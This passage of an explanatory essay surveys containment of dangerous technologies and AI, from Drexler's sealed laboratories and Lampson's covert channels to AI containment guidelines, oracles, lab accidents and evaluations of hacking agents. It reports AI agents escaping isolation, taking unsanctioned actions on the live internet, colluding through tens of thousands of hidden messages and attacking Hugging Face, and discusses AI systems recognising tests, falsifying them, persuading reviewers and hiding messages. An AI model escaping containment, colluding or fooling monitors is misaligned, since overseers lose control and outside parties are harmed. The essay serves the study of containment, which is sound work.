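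Biologists have experience with organisms that depend on laboratory conditions, through the weakened bacteria that the US guidelines of 1976 required. The EK2 standard allowed no more than one in 100 million cells to keep the added DNA alive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama in Birmingham developed the best-known strain, χ1776. It needed one compound to build its cell wall, which the human gut does not supply, and another to make DNA. Bile also killed it.

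Curtiss combined several weaknesses because a mutation can undo one. If one cell in a million loses its need for one compound, and one in a million independently loses its need for another, only one in a trillion will lose both. But a litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so it would contain about one such cell on average. A strain that exactly met the EK2 standard could leave 10,000 survivors if someone spilled a litre, which helps to explain why the Asilomar conference was so wary of large cultures.

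The DNA could also escape without the cell if it passed to a hardier bacterium, so the guidelines favoured DNA carriers that rarely move between cells. The weakened strains had a practical drawback, since χ1776 was slow and awkward to grow.

Making a replicator depend on a supplied vitamin protects better against accidents than against theft, because a thief may also take the vitamin or learn how to make it. Drexler considered theft and misuse the greater danger, so for him built-in dependence could only supplement the laboratory's walls.

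### How much safety an extra barrier adds

Drexler used a bridge to show how unreliable parts can form a reliable whole. The bridge needs five cables to stay up. Each cable breaks at random about once a year, and workers need a day to replace it. With only five cables, the bridge falls at the first break, after 73 days on average.

With a sixth cable, the bridge falls only if a second cable breaks while workers are replacing the first. The chance that one of the six breaks on a given day is about 6/365. The chance that one of the other five breaks during the day of repair is about 5/365. Multiplying them gives the daily risk:

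(6/365) × (5/365) ≈ 1 in 4,400

The bridge will therefore last about 4,400 days, or 12 years, on average. Drexler's figure was about ten years. The web edition of his book mentions a reader's objection to his arithmetic, but this rough method gives a similar answer.

Adding cables increases safety very quickly. If workers replace them one at a time, a bridge with seven cables lasts about 630 years on average, and one with ten lasts about 43 million. These figures assume that the cables fail independently. A shared fault, such as a flood that carries away the towers, disables every cable at once. If the daily chance of such a fault is 1 in 10,000, the bridge cannot last more than 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years.

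| Number of cables | Average life without a shared fault | Average life with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 years | 8 years |
| 7 | 630 years | 26 years |
| 10 | 43 million years | 27 years |

Adding three cables to a seven-cable bridge would extend its 26-year life by only about one year, while halving the chance of the flood would extend it to about 50 years. The same applies to the layers of sensors in Drexler's laboratory. If one design error disables all of them, the number of layers does not matter, so Drexler advises varying their designs.

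Repair is at least as important as the number of cables. Without it, a six-cable bridge would fall after about 134 days on average, and even a ten-cable bridge would last only 309 days. The same is true of systems that can rebuild their own parts, according to an article in the Foresight Institute's archives. In its table, the whole system lasts almost a hundred times longer when repairs take one hour instead of 100. To last very long, according to the article, a system also needs its remaining parts to be very unlikely to fail during a repair.

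Somebody has to notice when a containment barrier fails. A broken cable is easy to see, but a blocked sensor or a badly configured firewall may look just like a working one. Undetected failures can accumulate until the last barrier fails.

### Confining a program

Confining a program means keeping information in, which Drexler's laboratory does not attempt. More than a decade before Drexler's book, Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could use someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. A company might give its accounts to another firm's tax program. The company can see the result of a wrong calculation, but it will usually have no sign that the program has leaked its accounts.

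Lampson first required that the program keep no memory from one use to the next. Total isolation would then be enough, because a program that never calls another program cannot pass information to one. But he considered isolation quite impractical, because nearly every program needs the operating system to read a file or get processor time, and even those requests can carry information.

He therefore allowed the confined program to call other programs if they were either trustworthy or confined themselves. The operating system has to be among the trusted ones, so its designers must find every route by which it might leak and block each of them. Lampson sorted the routes into three kinds:

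- storage that the confined program can write to and another program can read;
- legitimate outputs, such as the bill for using the program;
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

The operating system can prevent leaks through storage fairly easily once its designers have identified all the storage involved. For the bill and the covert channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance what outsiders would observe. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from the owner's published prices, and the owner could refuse the job. The operating system would then enforce the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity.

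Such enforcement could take substantial resources, so he suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to allow a leak but keep it very slow. This can keep a large AI model from being copied out, but it doesn't protect short secrets. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes, while a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years.

The weakest part of the scheme is the search for leaks. Lampson gave examples of every kind he could think of, but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every leak in even a moderately complex system. Unlike a sealed room, a program has no surfaces that designers can inspect, and they cannot block a leak they have not thought of.

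### What an AI container must do

Lampson's customer worried about the program's owner. AI developers also have to consider what the program itself might do, and they may not know how capable it is. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability at most intellectual tasks. Testing is the main way to learn whether such a system is safe, but the test itself may be dangerous even if the system is not hostile. A system pursuing a high score in a game, for example, may treat a flaw in the game's software as another way to score.

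Three of the paper's six requirements keep the system and its effects inside the container. The container must block every input and output the developers did not intend, and must stop experiments on the same hardware from exchanging information. Staff must also be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, so the system should never be able to rewrite firmware, the basic software stored in a computer's components.

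The other requirements protect the results. Logs and debugging tools must show the computation that actually took place, and the tested system must not control them. Automatic checks called tripwires must be able to stop a run if something goes wrong, and the system must not be able to remove them or study them closely. Running the same test with the same inputs must give the same result, so that researchers can investigate strange behaviour.

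Walls like Drexler's do not protect the results, and a program, unlike a germ, might alter the record of its own test. Babcock and colleagues thought it was not enough to disconnect a computer from all networks, because disconnection removes many channels but does not protect the records or the hardware. It is also harder than it sounds, because developers sometimes create connections accidentally when they work around a technical problem. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues thought engineers could build a container that did, mainly from existing tools.

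*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) recommended combining different kinds of containment, such as physical isolation, a sandbox and a virtual machine, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the rest. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one. Researchers had found critical flaws in all the main products for creating both within the previous two years. Tripwires would alert staff to a broken layer before the AI system had time to work on the next.

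But the comparison with a bridge is too favorable, because a bridge's cables break at random, whereas a capable AI system might search each layer for flaws. A system good enough to get through one layer is more likely to get through the next, even when the layers have different designs. Its skill is a shared fault, so multiplying the separate chances of failure will make the container look safer than it is. People can be a shared fault too, because the same few employees often configure every layer and have the authority to remove it.

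### What developers will tolerate

Stronger containers are possible, but they make the work slower or less useful. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy divide containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment uses familiar measures such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds noticeable but manageable burdens, such as specialised hardware or independent supervision that staff test with regular drills. Heavy containment is supposed to hold even a system far more intelligent than people. It might allow the system to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, so that it could not persuade anyone to release it.

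A developer that adopted heavy containment would learn little and fall behind its competitors, so Babcock and colleagues expected responsible developers to go no further than medium containment. Inconvenient tools can also make a container less secure, because a frustrated researcher may disable an important protection to get past some restriction. This concern resembles the 1991 warning about tedious rules but is easier to believe, because the researcher is already inside the laboratory and able to disable the protection.

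The guidelines also suggest withholding information that might help a system escape, such as psychology books or manuals for the hardware it runs on. Hiding the details of a defence usually gives poor security, but the guidelines argue that it works better here because researchers control everything the system learns from. That reasoning suits a program trained only to play video games, but it applies less well to today's language models, because developers train them on public text that includes books on both subjects.

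Even with these measures, Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary way to test systems while researchers developed more lasting forms of safety, such as teaching a system what people value or designing it not to resist correction. A system with both properties would not need a container, but developers were unlikely to get either right at the first attempt. Containment is therefore a delaying tactic like Drexler's, but it gives researchers time to make the dangerous technology itself safe.

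### Why testing needs openings

The advantages of size and speed largely disappear with AI. A large model runs on many connected computers, so it does not fit into a tiny workspace. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy warned that the usual sandboxing tools were not built for such clusters. The graphics processors that do most of the computation add another difficulty because their control software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine.

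Enlarging a piece of security software may also make it easier to break, because it has more places for mistakes, whereas thickening a diamond shell makes it harder to cross. Drexler's alarm moves at the speed of electricity, while the escaping device has to cut through diamond. With software, the program's output and the alarm that should stop it both travel as electrical signals, and a human supervisor is far slower than either.

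The hardest problem is that some tests need connections. Developers now often test agents, which are language models connected to tools, memory and a computer on which they can run commands. To find out whether an agent can break into a network, testers have to give it hacking tools and a network to attack. The agent may also need to download software packages during the test. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of research on such systems, Siddik (2026) says it is still unclear whether testers can secure the download route without disrupting the work that depends on it.

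For many tests, testers should replace the real network with a simulated one. But a crude simulation may not reveal what an agent can do, while a realistic one contains targets that look like real companies. If the realistic simulation is accidentally connected to the internet, the agent may not be able to tell which targets are real. Drexler's users did not face this tradeoff, because a few million atoms in a space the width of a hair behave as they would outside it.

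### What a containment claim should state

Saying only that a model "ran in a sandbox" tells others little about how well it was contained. The research agenda in Siddik's review, which responds partly to breaches that AI companies disclosed in July 2026, calls for containment claims specific enough for others to test. Each claim should describe the exact configuration, the agent's tools, its privileges on the computer, and every permitted outside connection. It should state what the container is supposed to withstand (the threat model) and give a measured or justified upper limit on the chance of escape. Siddik also includes the conditions for stopping a test and the people responsible for responding.

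A proper claim might describe an agent that has a code editor and a command line, no administrator rights, and one connection to a store of approved packages. It would specify whether the container is meant to withstand only mistakes or also deliberate escape attempts. It would list the events that stop the test, such as contact with any address not on an approved list, and identify the person who can stop it. Someone outside the company could then check whether the other connections are closed.

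Some of that checking has to happen before the test begins. Siddik recommends that operators find and test every route out, list the permitted targets, and restrict the agent's passwords and tools to those targets. During the run they should keep network records and transcripts detailed enough to reveal a violation promptly. They also need a plan for pausing the test, notifying anyone affected and preserving the evidence. The plan should assign these duties, particularly when one company supplies the model and another runs the test environment.

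These recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. One person selected and classified the material for the review, much of which had not been peer reviewed. Siddik says the companies' reports do not measure how well any single control works, and does not claim that any one control would have prevented the breaches.

The limit on the chance of escape will be the hardest item to supply. If 3,000 independent tests produce no escape, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance per run is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate just under that, 100,000 further runs would still produce nearly 100 escapes on average. The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble the tested ones. A more capable model breaks that assumption, so the developer would have to establish the limit again for each new model, before anyone knows how capable it is.

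## Studying the danger inside and reviewing what comes out

Containment gives researchers time, but the time is wasted unless they learn to defend against whatever is inside. Drexler wanted engineers to build replicators too dangerous to allow outside, release them in sealed laboratories and see whether prototype defences destroyed them. When a defence failed, the engineers would improve it and try again.

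The contests would be quick. At the copying speed in Drexler's illustration, one replicator would multiply into about a million in roughly five and a half hours, so a hopeless defence would usually fail within a day. Thousands of people could run contests at once.

Contests are good at exposing bad defences, but they are weaker evidence that a winning defence is good enough, because it has beaten only the replicators that somebody thought to build. An active shield would also have to find a few replicators in a forest or an ocean before they multiplied, and nobody can rehearse that search in a workspace the width of a hair. Engineers would have to rely on calculation for that part, or on larger and riskier trials.

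The contests would also produce designs that had defeated the best available defence. Drexler's rules allow information to leave the laboratory, so somebody would have to decide what to do with these designs.

### A proposal to experiment on unsafe AI

*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members often discuss the risks of AI, proposes contained experiments on AI systems. It imagines that around 2040 a large government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project creates a human-level AI before anyone can guarantee that such a system is safe. The post argues that developers could still study the system behind ordinary computer security, and that they might have no better way to learn how to make it safe.

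The argument depends on how capable the first systems are. Many people on the forum feared that an AI able to improve itself would quickly become far more intelligent than its makers. The author replied that the AI would need permission to change its own code, resources such as data and hardware, and enough intelligence to make useful changes. Developers can directly restrict access to the code and the resources. As for intelligence, the author expected the first systems to be slow, fragile prototypes, more like the first nuclear reactor (the Chicago Pile) than the first nuclear bomb test (Trinity).

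If so, developers would have several years to build and study a series of AIs that could not break out. A failsafe would freeze the computation if too much of the code changed too fast, and staff would keep strict control of every copy. Perhaps no data would go in or out without human approval. Researchers could set honeypots, tempting opportunities to misbehave that staff secretly watch. They could also test how well they can read an AI's reasoning, and whether the constraints they impose survive when it modifies itself.

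One reader agreed that experiments were probably the only way to make progress, because designs that engineers call provably safe typically turn out not to be, since a physical system always has some aspect that the theory left out. Another suggested making AI safer by leaving things out, just as a nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because it lacks a bomb's parts. The author liked this idea and applied it to procedure, arguing that staff are less likely to release an AI if their project has no official option to do so.

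The proposal's weak point is its treatment of ability as a single level that rises slowly. The models developers now test are much better than most people at some tasks, including breaking into computers, and worse at others. Containment has to withstand a system's best skill, which may be far above its average. The failsafe would also miss the most important changes, because a language model's code normally stays the same while its abilities grow during training.

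### A simulated attack on a company network

Researchers now often do contained studies of AI by giving a model a dangerous task in an artificial setting. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such study from April 2026, in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, evaluated a model made by Anthropic.

In the institute's simpler tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". At the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. But these challenges test skills one at a time, and an attack on a real company requires dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from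 first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. According to The Decoder's news report *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker starts without any login details.

Testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed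 it.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an analysis by a research organisation, also describes the later version as much stronger. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so some people who thought Mythos Preview unremarkable were right about the version they had in mind. A test result applies to one version of a model, and the model's name alone may not identify that version.

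The simulation was easier to attack than a well-run network. Nobody defended it, it lacked some common security tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The institute plans to add active monitoring and a real-time response to attacks, which would bring its work closer to Drexler's contests by including a defence. It also has to keep the attacks inside the simulation. In July 2026, its agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two other challenges, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*.

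### Novices in a real laboratory

A model can attack a network by itself, but somebody has to do the laboratory work to make a biological weapon. To find out how much AI helps with that work, researchers have to test people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

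Participants in the trial practised the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they tried to make was a harmless substitute, a modified adeno-associated virus of a kind common in gene therapy. They worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. They received safety training but no other instruction, and had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

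The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI made participants worse at the tasks.

The trial is also poor evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Several other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

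After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit, but a tenfold benefit is very unlikely for novices using these models in this way.

People more skilled at using AI might have done better. Participants had four hours of training with the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors an expert might have noticed. But heavier users were no more likely to grow cells successfully, so more use without more skill would probably not have helped. The models are also old now. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the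 39-day study, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### What a failed test proves

When a model completes a simulated attack, testers know it can do so under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or testers may have given it poor instructions, too little computing time or the wrong tools.

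The AI Security Institute found a clear case of this in its shorter tests. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks but sometimes failed the sixth, which it solved on every attempt once the limit was removed. The institute says its results understate what models can do, because of both the limit and its simple supporting software. It allowed 100 million tokens on the simulated networks and expects results would have kept improving with more.

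Results also go out of date. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-month-old measurement would be too low by a factor of about 2.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an unsafe AI would probably have a motive to falsify tests so that researchers thought it safe. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people. The models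 were answering a direct question, so this does not show that they notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour when they do.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters less when the test measures ability than when it measures conduct. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown its skill even if it knew the network was fake, but one that ignores a honeypot may be trustworthy or may have spotted the honeypot. The experiments proposed in 2014 would therefore become less informative as the systems improved. Drexler's contests avoid this problem because a simple replicator behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

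Even a perfect test may come too late, because an agent can become good at breaking into computers during training, before anyone has scheduled a test. Developers train agents partly by having them attempt large numbers of tasks with software tools. The two versions of Mythos Preview suggest how much a model can change between one test and the next. Containment therefore has to begin with training and be strong enough for what the model might be able to do by the end. Developers can test the model at intervals and stop the run if it is more capable than they expected, but they will still have to guess what happens between tests.

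### When the design is itself the hazard

Under Drexler's proposal, designs could leave the laboratory as long as nobody outside could build them. In 2011, biologists had to decide what to do with a dangerous design that laboratories in many countries might be able to build.

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily. With NIH funding, each team made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

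In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board feared that a person or a state might use the details to start a pandemic. Supporters of full publication argued that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for, and that other scientists had to be able to check the results. Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference in September, so complete secrecy was no longer possible.

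Partial publication would have required a way to send the missing details only to scientists with a good reason to see them, and officials had no workable system for this. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board looked at revised versions, which explained, among other things, that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government still made Fouchier get an export licence before sending his final version to *Science*. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted about a year.

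No virus is known to have escaped from either laboratory. The dispute over publication was about information, which laboratory containment isn't designed to control. Reviewers became seriously involved only after the teams had finished, when no option was good. If they had reviewed the plans beforehand, they could have asked whether the results would be worth having and who should receive them.

The trial with novices came closer to this. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised publication. The board was not fully independent, because two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. This probably mattered little because the main results are success rates, which would not help anyone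 make a virus. A board reviewing a working method for making a dangerous virus would need to be more independent of people with an interest in the result.

### Confining an AI that has to answer questions

An AI model has to stay inside because it is information that anyone with enough computing power can run. But people build AI for the information it produces, such as answers, programs and plans, so a release review has to let some of this out without letting it do harm.

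Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. If a master spent one minute reading a message, the prisoners would have almost two years to plan the next one.

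Vinge's story combines an advantage in speed with an advantage in skill. Operators can remove the speed advantage by stopping the computer while they read its output, because a program that is not running cannot plan. The skill advantage is harder to deal with, because if an AI's advice is better than anything its operators could have produced, they may not understand what will happen when they follow it.

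In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the opposite extreme, an AI in a simulated world from which no information could leave. This would be safe, but nobody outside could observe the AI or learn anything from it. Observing it would let information out, and that information could affect what the observers do. Any useful container for AI therefore has to let some information out deliberately, as Drexler's laboratory did.

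A compromise is to build an oracle, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considers physical isolation, limits on the answers, rules for the people asking the questions and ways to shape the oracle's goals. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later noted that an oracle would have a reason to escape, because it could then get more computing power and perhaps control the questions people asked it. Even so, he thought that if superintelligence were only ten years away, developers should build an oracle with restricted answers and no internet access instead of a general-purpose agent. Drexler himself later argued that useful AI need not be boxed.

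Bostrom also suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agreed. This would catch mistakes that only one oracle made, but not a shared fault, such as an error in data they had all learned from. Oracles with similar aims might also independently choose the same misleading answer.

### What the undecidability result proves

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues used a theorem from computer science to argue that no general method can contain a superintelligent AI. They reasoned that such an AI could run any program, so containing it would require a way to tell whether any given program would do harm. The proof that no such method exists has four steps:

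1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in a harmless simulation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes, and does none if T runs for ever.
4. By applying the checker to the new program, anyone could find out whether T ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this question for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

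The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title claims. Engineers can still prove that particular programs have particular properties. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove harmless. It would reject many safe programs, but that is tolerable if approving a dangerous one would be catastrophic. Turing's theorem also concerns programs that may run forever with unlimited memory, whereas anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a billion steps by running it for that many.

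A physical barrier also doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. A computer with no network connection stays disconnected even if nobody knows how its program would use one. The theorem is a good objection to releasing any AI as soon as an automatic test certifies it harmless. A more immediate problem with that plan is that nobody can define harm precisely enough for a program to test for it.

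### Human reviewers and narrow outputs

When a program cannot check what comes out, people have to, and they can be persuaded. In a handful of informal trials beginning in 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and talked some of the people playing his guards into releasing him, though he did not publish the conversations. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) provides stronger evidence. It reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

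A donor has much less reason to resist than a trained reviewer who expects manipulation, so the same advantage might not appear in a laboratory. But a laboratory that relies on its reviewers' judgement can no longer assume they will recognise a bad argument from an AI. Adding more reviewers may help less than expected, because an argument that persuades one of them may persuade the rest.

Operators can respond by restricting what the AI may say. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a persuasive letter of 300 words contains about 1,500 bits. An AI limited to yes-or-no answers would need about 1,500 questions, all chosen by the operators, to send it. Babcock and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to outputs to destroy hidden messages, and warn that untrained staff must not come across messages from the AI by accident. Even a report that a tripwire has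 gone off might need censoring, because its details could contain a message from the AI.

Narrow outputs make manipulation harder, but they do not make the answers safe to follow. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one chemical compound out of a million. If a company then manufactures that compound without understanding what it does, the narrow outputs have not protected anyone.

A delay gives reviewers time to understand an answer before anyone uses it, as in Drexler's public safety review of new materials. They can test it and consult people who have never talked to the AI. The AI cannot hurry them or adjust its argument in response to their reactions. Review works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, a simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof step by step, and it will reject a false one however persuasive the AI is. Software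 is harder to check, because a program can pass every test and still contain a hidden flaw.

Many of AI companies' products could not work under these restrictions. An agent that repairs a computer network may have to issue hundreds of commands, each depending on the result of the one before, and it would be useless if a committee had to study every command for a week. Developers can keep a new model's outputs narrow and delayed while they investigate it, but they will have to lift most of these restrictions when they deploy it.

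## How often containment has failed

Nobody has built Drexler's sealed laboratory, so its failure rate is unknown. But biologists have kept dangerous germs behind barriers for decades, and AI companies have more recently tried to keep hacking agents inside simulated networks. Both kinds of barrier have failed. The biological failures are older, so investigators have had time to trace most of them to a cause.

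### Accidents in biological laboratories

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later went to the city to investigate, and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and that livestock had died further along the same line. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. Ken Alibek, a former official in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that nobody had replaced it.

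The virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, infected laboratory workers in three cities within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. In Singapore, a student who thought he was handling West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. In Taipei, a researcher caught it while cleaning up spilled waste in a maximum-containment laboratory. In Beijing, staff had treated the virus to kill it and then used it in an ordinary laboratory, but the treatment had not worked. The Beijing infections spread to other people, and nine people in all fell ill, including one researcher's mother, who died.

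In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine company shared a site. The strain matched one that both kept. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains into the soil, and that construction vehicles had then carried contaminated mud off the site. The institute, the company and the government had known for years that the drains needed replacing, but had not funded the work.

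In Singapore, Beijing and Pirbright, staff were careful with what they knew to be dangerous, but the virus escaped by a route they thought was safe. In Singapore the route was a sample of something else, in Beijing it was a batch of supposedly dead virus, and at Pirbright it was a drain. More layers of containment around the main laboratory would not have helped.

The 1977 H1N1 influenza epidemic may be the worst containment failure, but it is also the least certain case. H1N1 disappeared in 1957, then returned in 1977 and spread around the world. Its genes were almost the same as those of strains from about 1950. A virus that had kept infecting people would have changed a great deal, so this one had almost certainly been stored in a freezer. Some scientists blame a laboratory accident. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a trial of a live vaccine was more likely, partly because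 some early samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as deliberately weakened viruses often do. If they are right, people caused the epidemic without any laboratory barrier failing. Whether it belongs in a count of laboratory escapes therefore depends on evidence that nobody may ever find.

### The risk in a year of influenza research

A list of accidents does not give a rate, because it omits all the years of work in which nothing escaped. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in biosecurity, tried to estimate a rate for experiments that make dangerous influenza viruses more transmissible, like those on ferrets. Their calculation had four steps:

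1. American laboratories working with tightly regulated germs at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
2. Models of how influenza spreads gave a chance of between 5 and 60 per cent that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak.
3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each laboratory-year.
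4. Such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, depending mainly on how deadly the virus was.

At a chance of 0.1 per cent, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, the range Lipsitch and Inglesby published. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would rise to about 18 per cent, and the chance of a pandemic to between 1 and 10 per cent.

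Ron Fouchier, whose team had done one of the ferret experiments, replied in 2015 that the infection rate came from laboratories that weren't comparable to his. None of the four infections involved influenza. His staff worked in a more secure building, and they had vaccines, antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan. He also argued that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. After allowing for these protections, he calculated that his kind of research would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

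The first objection is fair. Four infections are too few to give a precise rate even for the laboratories that reported them, since the true figure could easily be from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, and a better laboratory should do better. But Fouchier's figure is much harder to believe. It is at least three million times lower than the estimate he was criticising, and no safety record could support it. Ten years without an infection would be quite likely even if the annual risk were several per cent. The rest of the reduction must come from multiplying the benefits of separate protections, which is valid only if they fail independently. A worker who hides a fever to avoid quarantine, for example, may also have skipped a vaccination. If a shared fault like this caused even one infection in a million years, that risk alone would be greater than Fouchier's estimate of the total.

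Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is best read as a rough guide to an average laboratory, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Even the lowest figure in the estimate is high for an experiment that might kill millions. AI testers have no comparable estimate, but they began to accumulate a record in 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious known breach was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's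 systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

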